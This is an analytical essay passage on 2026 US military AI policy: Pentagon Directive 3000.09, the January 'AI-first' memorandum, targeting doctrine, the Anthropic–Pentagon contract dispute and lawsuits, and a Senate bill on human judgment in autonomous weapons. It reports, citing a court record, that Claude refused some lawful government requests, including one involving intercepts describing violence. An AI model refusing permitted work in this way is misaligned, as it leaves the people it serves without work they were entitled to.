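Like the British ministry, the Pentagon does not seem to publish a count of the weapons it has refused. A count would be easier for the Pentagon to produce, because Directive 3000.09 identifies the senior officials who can reject an autonomous weapon and it would only have to add up their decisions. Without that count, outsiders have to rely on an audit, a strategy memorandum, press accounts, a lawsuit and a bill.

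### The senior review

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) expected the plan to force hard decisions about which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

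The reviewers may have had no weapons to assess, or they may have approved or rejected some in secret. If they had none to assess, the reason may be that engineers could not yet build a reliable autonomous weapon, rather than that the directive stopped them. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said at the time that the department was struggling to adopt the advances from the last breakthrough in machine learning. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a university robotics centre, said the department's AI mostly helped people understand a situation and that none was "running around on its own".

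The army's plans for autonomous "fires", its word for artillery, rockets and similar weapons, will provide a better test. On 1 October 2026 the acting Secretary of the Army, Adam Telle, told the service to speed up their fielding by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If any of these weapons choose their own targets on land, the three officials should review them. If none reaches the officials, either the army has kept a person selecting the targets or somebody has waived the review.

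### Staff for ethics and staff for speed

The Government Accountability Office's audit found that only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches the responsible-AI guidelines were filled by February 2026. The Pentagon is putting far more effort into fielding autonomous weapons. The administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion for a single drone initiative in the 2027 fiscal year, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

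On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, also ordered staff to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. They are to develop a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines by 2 December.

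A single command could improve human judgement by, for example, noticing that three different drones mistake combine harvesters for rocket launchers and making every supplier fix the fault. But it would need someone on its staff whose job is to look for such faults and who has the authority to delay a weapon because of them, a role that three people teaching guidelines to the whole department cannot fill.

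### The memorandum of January 2026

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

Hegseth's memorandum did not cancel Directive 3000.09's clause on human judgment. It does not mention human judgment, the directive or the 2020 principles, and a directive normally stays in force until somebody cancels or replaces it. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would have made little sense if Hegseth had already scrapped its central clause. A defence official also cited the directive as current policy that month, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is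 Up For Debate*. The memorandum has a classified annex, which could contain more, but Human Rights Watch does not refer to it.

Repealing the directive would still have left commanders with rules to follow. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw its last revision, explained to Schneider that the directive governs how the department develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance on the use of force, written by lawyers, governs whether a person takes a real part in the decision to use weapons.

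Human Rights Watch had good reason to worry, however, because the memorandum makes the requirement easier to avoid. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", which could include the directive's, since it is not a statute. He may have been thinking mainly of slow security approvals, but the text does not exclude weapons policy. Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review only for urgent military need, and the weapon must still be tested. The memorandum sets no such condition for the board and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate.

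Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. That guidance presumably includes the 2020 principles and the instructions for applying them, so staff could weaken either without anyone announcing a change of policy.

Defense One (2026) slightly overstates Hegseth's memorandum by counting responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers. The memorandum's list of blockers covers data sharing, security authorisations, testing, contracting and hiring, but not ethics. Hegseth redefines responsible AI in a separate paragraph. Under the 2020 principles, "responsible" meant that personnel exercise judgment and care. In the memorandum, it means using models without ideological "tuning" and without a supplier's limits on lawful military uses. A programme manager could meet the new definition without considering what an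 operator can judge.

The memorandum also requires the department to be able to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. This matters most for decision-support systems, which the directive's retesting rule apparently does not cover. Thirty days is long enough for a useful test. Testers could plant 50 false targets among 950 sound ones, and five reviewers handling 20 a day each would finish in ten days. But the memorandum does not require any such test. It orders measures of speed, usage, "mission impact" and the objectivity of models, and does not mention wrongful strikes. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system will not behave as people intend. He offered no evidence that this is true of software that recommends targets, though it may be true of software that drafts supply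 orders.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how the American armed forces decide what to attack. It was revised in April, and the main public source for the revision is Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV. According to that account, the revised doctrine has a new chapter on the future, in which AI is expected to initiate actions while people monitor them.

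That would move people, roughly, from in the loop to on the loop. An operator who has to approve each attack can stop one by doing nothing, but if she only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless she notices a problem and acts in time. It is unclear how much the doctrine would change, because "actions" could mean sending a drone to take another picture as well as firing a missile, though the chapter also envisages completely autonomous systems.

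The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines without supplying them, although the department had adopted ethical principles for AI six years earlier. This suggests that the officers who wrote the chapter did not think those principles gave them clear enough guidance. The updated directive might provide it, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but the department decides which decisions are critical. The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This last statement describes present practice and the chapter concerns the future, so both can be accurate.

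An official also told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This describes the directive poorly, because the directive sets up a review for autonomous weapons and exempts supervised ship defences from it. The Pentagon will have to write a new requirement into the update if it wants a person in the loop for every strike.

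Other parts of the doctrine could help human judgement. An appendix warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for the effects and timing of attacks in their area. The doctrine also proposes using AI to compare data from several sources before an attack. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check might have found the school in Minab, if the second source did not repeat the first one's mistake.

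### Anthropic's limits on Claude

When a state's principles are loose, a supplier may try to impose stricter limits of its own. In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but they later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Hegseth's memorandum had made this a general demand by giving officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

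Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that mass surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. According to Bloomberg, the company also insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force.

The Pentagon objected that commanders could not be sure Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that supports neither limit, recounts from the court record that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad added to the concern.

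Both sides were therefore worried about reliability. Anthropic feared Claude would pick the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared it would refuse to help in the middle of an operation. An intelligence tool that rejects an intercept because it describes violence is faulty, but removing the limit on autonomous weapons would not fix that. The Pentagon's worry about refusals is a weaker argument against a limit the supplier states openly, because a commander who knows Claude can't be used for a task can plan to use something else. The Pentagon also argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide what their armed forces may lawfully do. That is a good reason for a government to refuse a supplier's terms, but not obviously a reason to keep the supplier out of other defence work.

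On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the formal decision followed on 3 March. The department began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their defence work. Hegseth had meanwhile signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which agreed to "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch. That phrase makes the government's own rules the main limit on how the products are used. An autonomous weapon would still have to pass a legal review and, unless exempt, the senior review.

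Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and so far the results conflict.

| Court | Law | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Covers adversaries who might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | The designation was unlawful |
| Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 | Covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate a system's operation | The designation was lawful, by two votes to one |

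In the second case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, finding that the government had acted because the company refused the contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

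On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, warning that no developer could keep a promise of safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September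 panel had delayed the effect of its ruling.

Anthropic's limits restricted only what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and the Pentagon could buy another model. The limits probably did not change any weapon. Horowitz told Schneider that the Pentagon was not using language models to power autonomous weapons and was not talking about doing so, which is one reason he called the dispute needless. He also objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what it covers.

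The limit also did not cover decision-support systems. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise the 1,000 attacks on Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. If people approved those attacks, the ban on fully autonomous weapons did not apply, however little time the reviewers had. A supplier that cares about human judgement would need terms on how people review targets. It would also need to know how the armed forces were using its model, which may be hard to find out on classified networks.

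### What the Senate bill would require

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on military AI to its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy for the armed forces (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

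The bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stronger than the directive's central clause, which requires only that a weapon allow judgement. Under the bill, the department would fail in its duty if an operator had an adequate screen but ignored it. The bill still leaves "appropriate" undefined, and NOTUS points out that it does not specify what the judgement would look like. Systems would also have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

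Several of the other requirements are specific enough for engineers to build and test:

- People must be able to supervise the system and intervene or end its operation.
- It must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- It must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- It must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

Taken literally, the first two would rule out any missile that nobody can contact after launch, such as one that homes in on radars. The committee presumably did not intend this, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. Perhaps an automatic abort would count as a way of ending the operation. Whether it does would determine if the bill forces engineers to redesign drones that operate under jamming.

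The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. This would extend the requirement to the targeting software that the directive apparently misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that weapons work as expected against an adversary who adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

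A new repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reports of near misses could supply the missing evidence on how often human review catches a bad target. But a headquarters that fears blame for a near miss will not report it, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that near misses are rare.

The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July a motion to begin debating it failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends* records several further attempts later that month. In mid-November the Senate and House still had to negotiate and pass a final version. Senator Tim Kaine expected that to happen together with a deal on defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

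Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Reed is in line to chair the committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. If negotiators drop his rules from this year's bill, he will be well placed to try again, though a president who dislikes the rules could veto a later bill that includes them.

### The effect on design so far

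The public evidence supports the second grade on the four-grade scale, which means that a procedure was added. The Pentagon has a senior review, training requirements and guidelines that most of the audited AI projects have at least begun to apply. The review and the phrase about human judgment are older than the AI principles, so only what the department added later can be credited to the principles, such as the 2023 requirement to check a weapon's AI against them.

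The clearest known design change is the set of new checks in Maven, which followed the deaths in Minab and was probably a response to them. The clearest known refusal came from Anthropic, under its own policy rather than the Pentagon's. Officials may have changed or refused other weapons in secret, and companies may have kept a person in control to avoid the senior review. But since January the department's leadership has been trying to remove procedures, so even the second grade may not last.

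### Who can enforce a limit and who can withdraw it

The same limit on a weapon, such as a requirement that a person choose every target, could appear in a principle, a contract or a statute.

| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle or directive | Pentagon officials, if their superiors support them | The Secretary of War, without asking Congress |
| Contract term | The supplier, by suing, ending the contract or building the limit into its product | Both sides by agreement; the Pentagon can also change supplier |
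| Statute | Congress, through money, hearings and required reports; courts in some cases | Only Congress, by passing another law, unless the statute allows waivers |

Principles are the easiest kind of rule to adopt and to abandon. The officials who enforce them work for the defence secretary, who can withdraw them. They still have some value, because large organisations follow written rules out of habit and a secretary who scraps one may face awkward questions. But a secretary can also weaken a principle without withdrawing it, by no longer filling the posts of the people who apply it.

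A supplier can enforce a contract term from outside the government, with money at stake and a right to sue. Relatives of people killed abroad in a wrongful strike seldom have anything comparable. The supplier can also build the limit into its software, so that it works without anyone's cooperation, although the June presidential memorandum on military AI is meant to prevent companies from disabling or altering systems on their own. But the term lasts only as long as the Pentagon needs that supplier. If every rival accepts "any lawful use", the Pentagon loses little by refusing a strict supplier. It would lose more if no other model were as good, which may be why the former officials stressed the Pentagon's continued interest in one of Anthropic's newer models.

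A statute is the hardest of the three to pass, as the failed vote in July shows, but the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The Senate took its phrase about appropriate human judgment from the directive, so putting it into law would do little to clarify what an engineer has to build. It would mainly stop a secretary acting alone from dropping the requirement. Horowitz is relaxed about the update to the directive, but he told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" with a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

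Congress would then have to check that the Pentagon obeyed. Courts rarely second-guess how commanders use weapons, so enforcement would depend mostly on members of Congress reading the incident reports and withholding money when the reports are bad or missing. Enforcement would also depend on having enough testers. If Congress gives the test office a new legal duty but accepts the proposed two-thirds cut to its budget, the office won't have the staff to carry out the tests the law requires.
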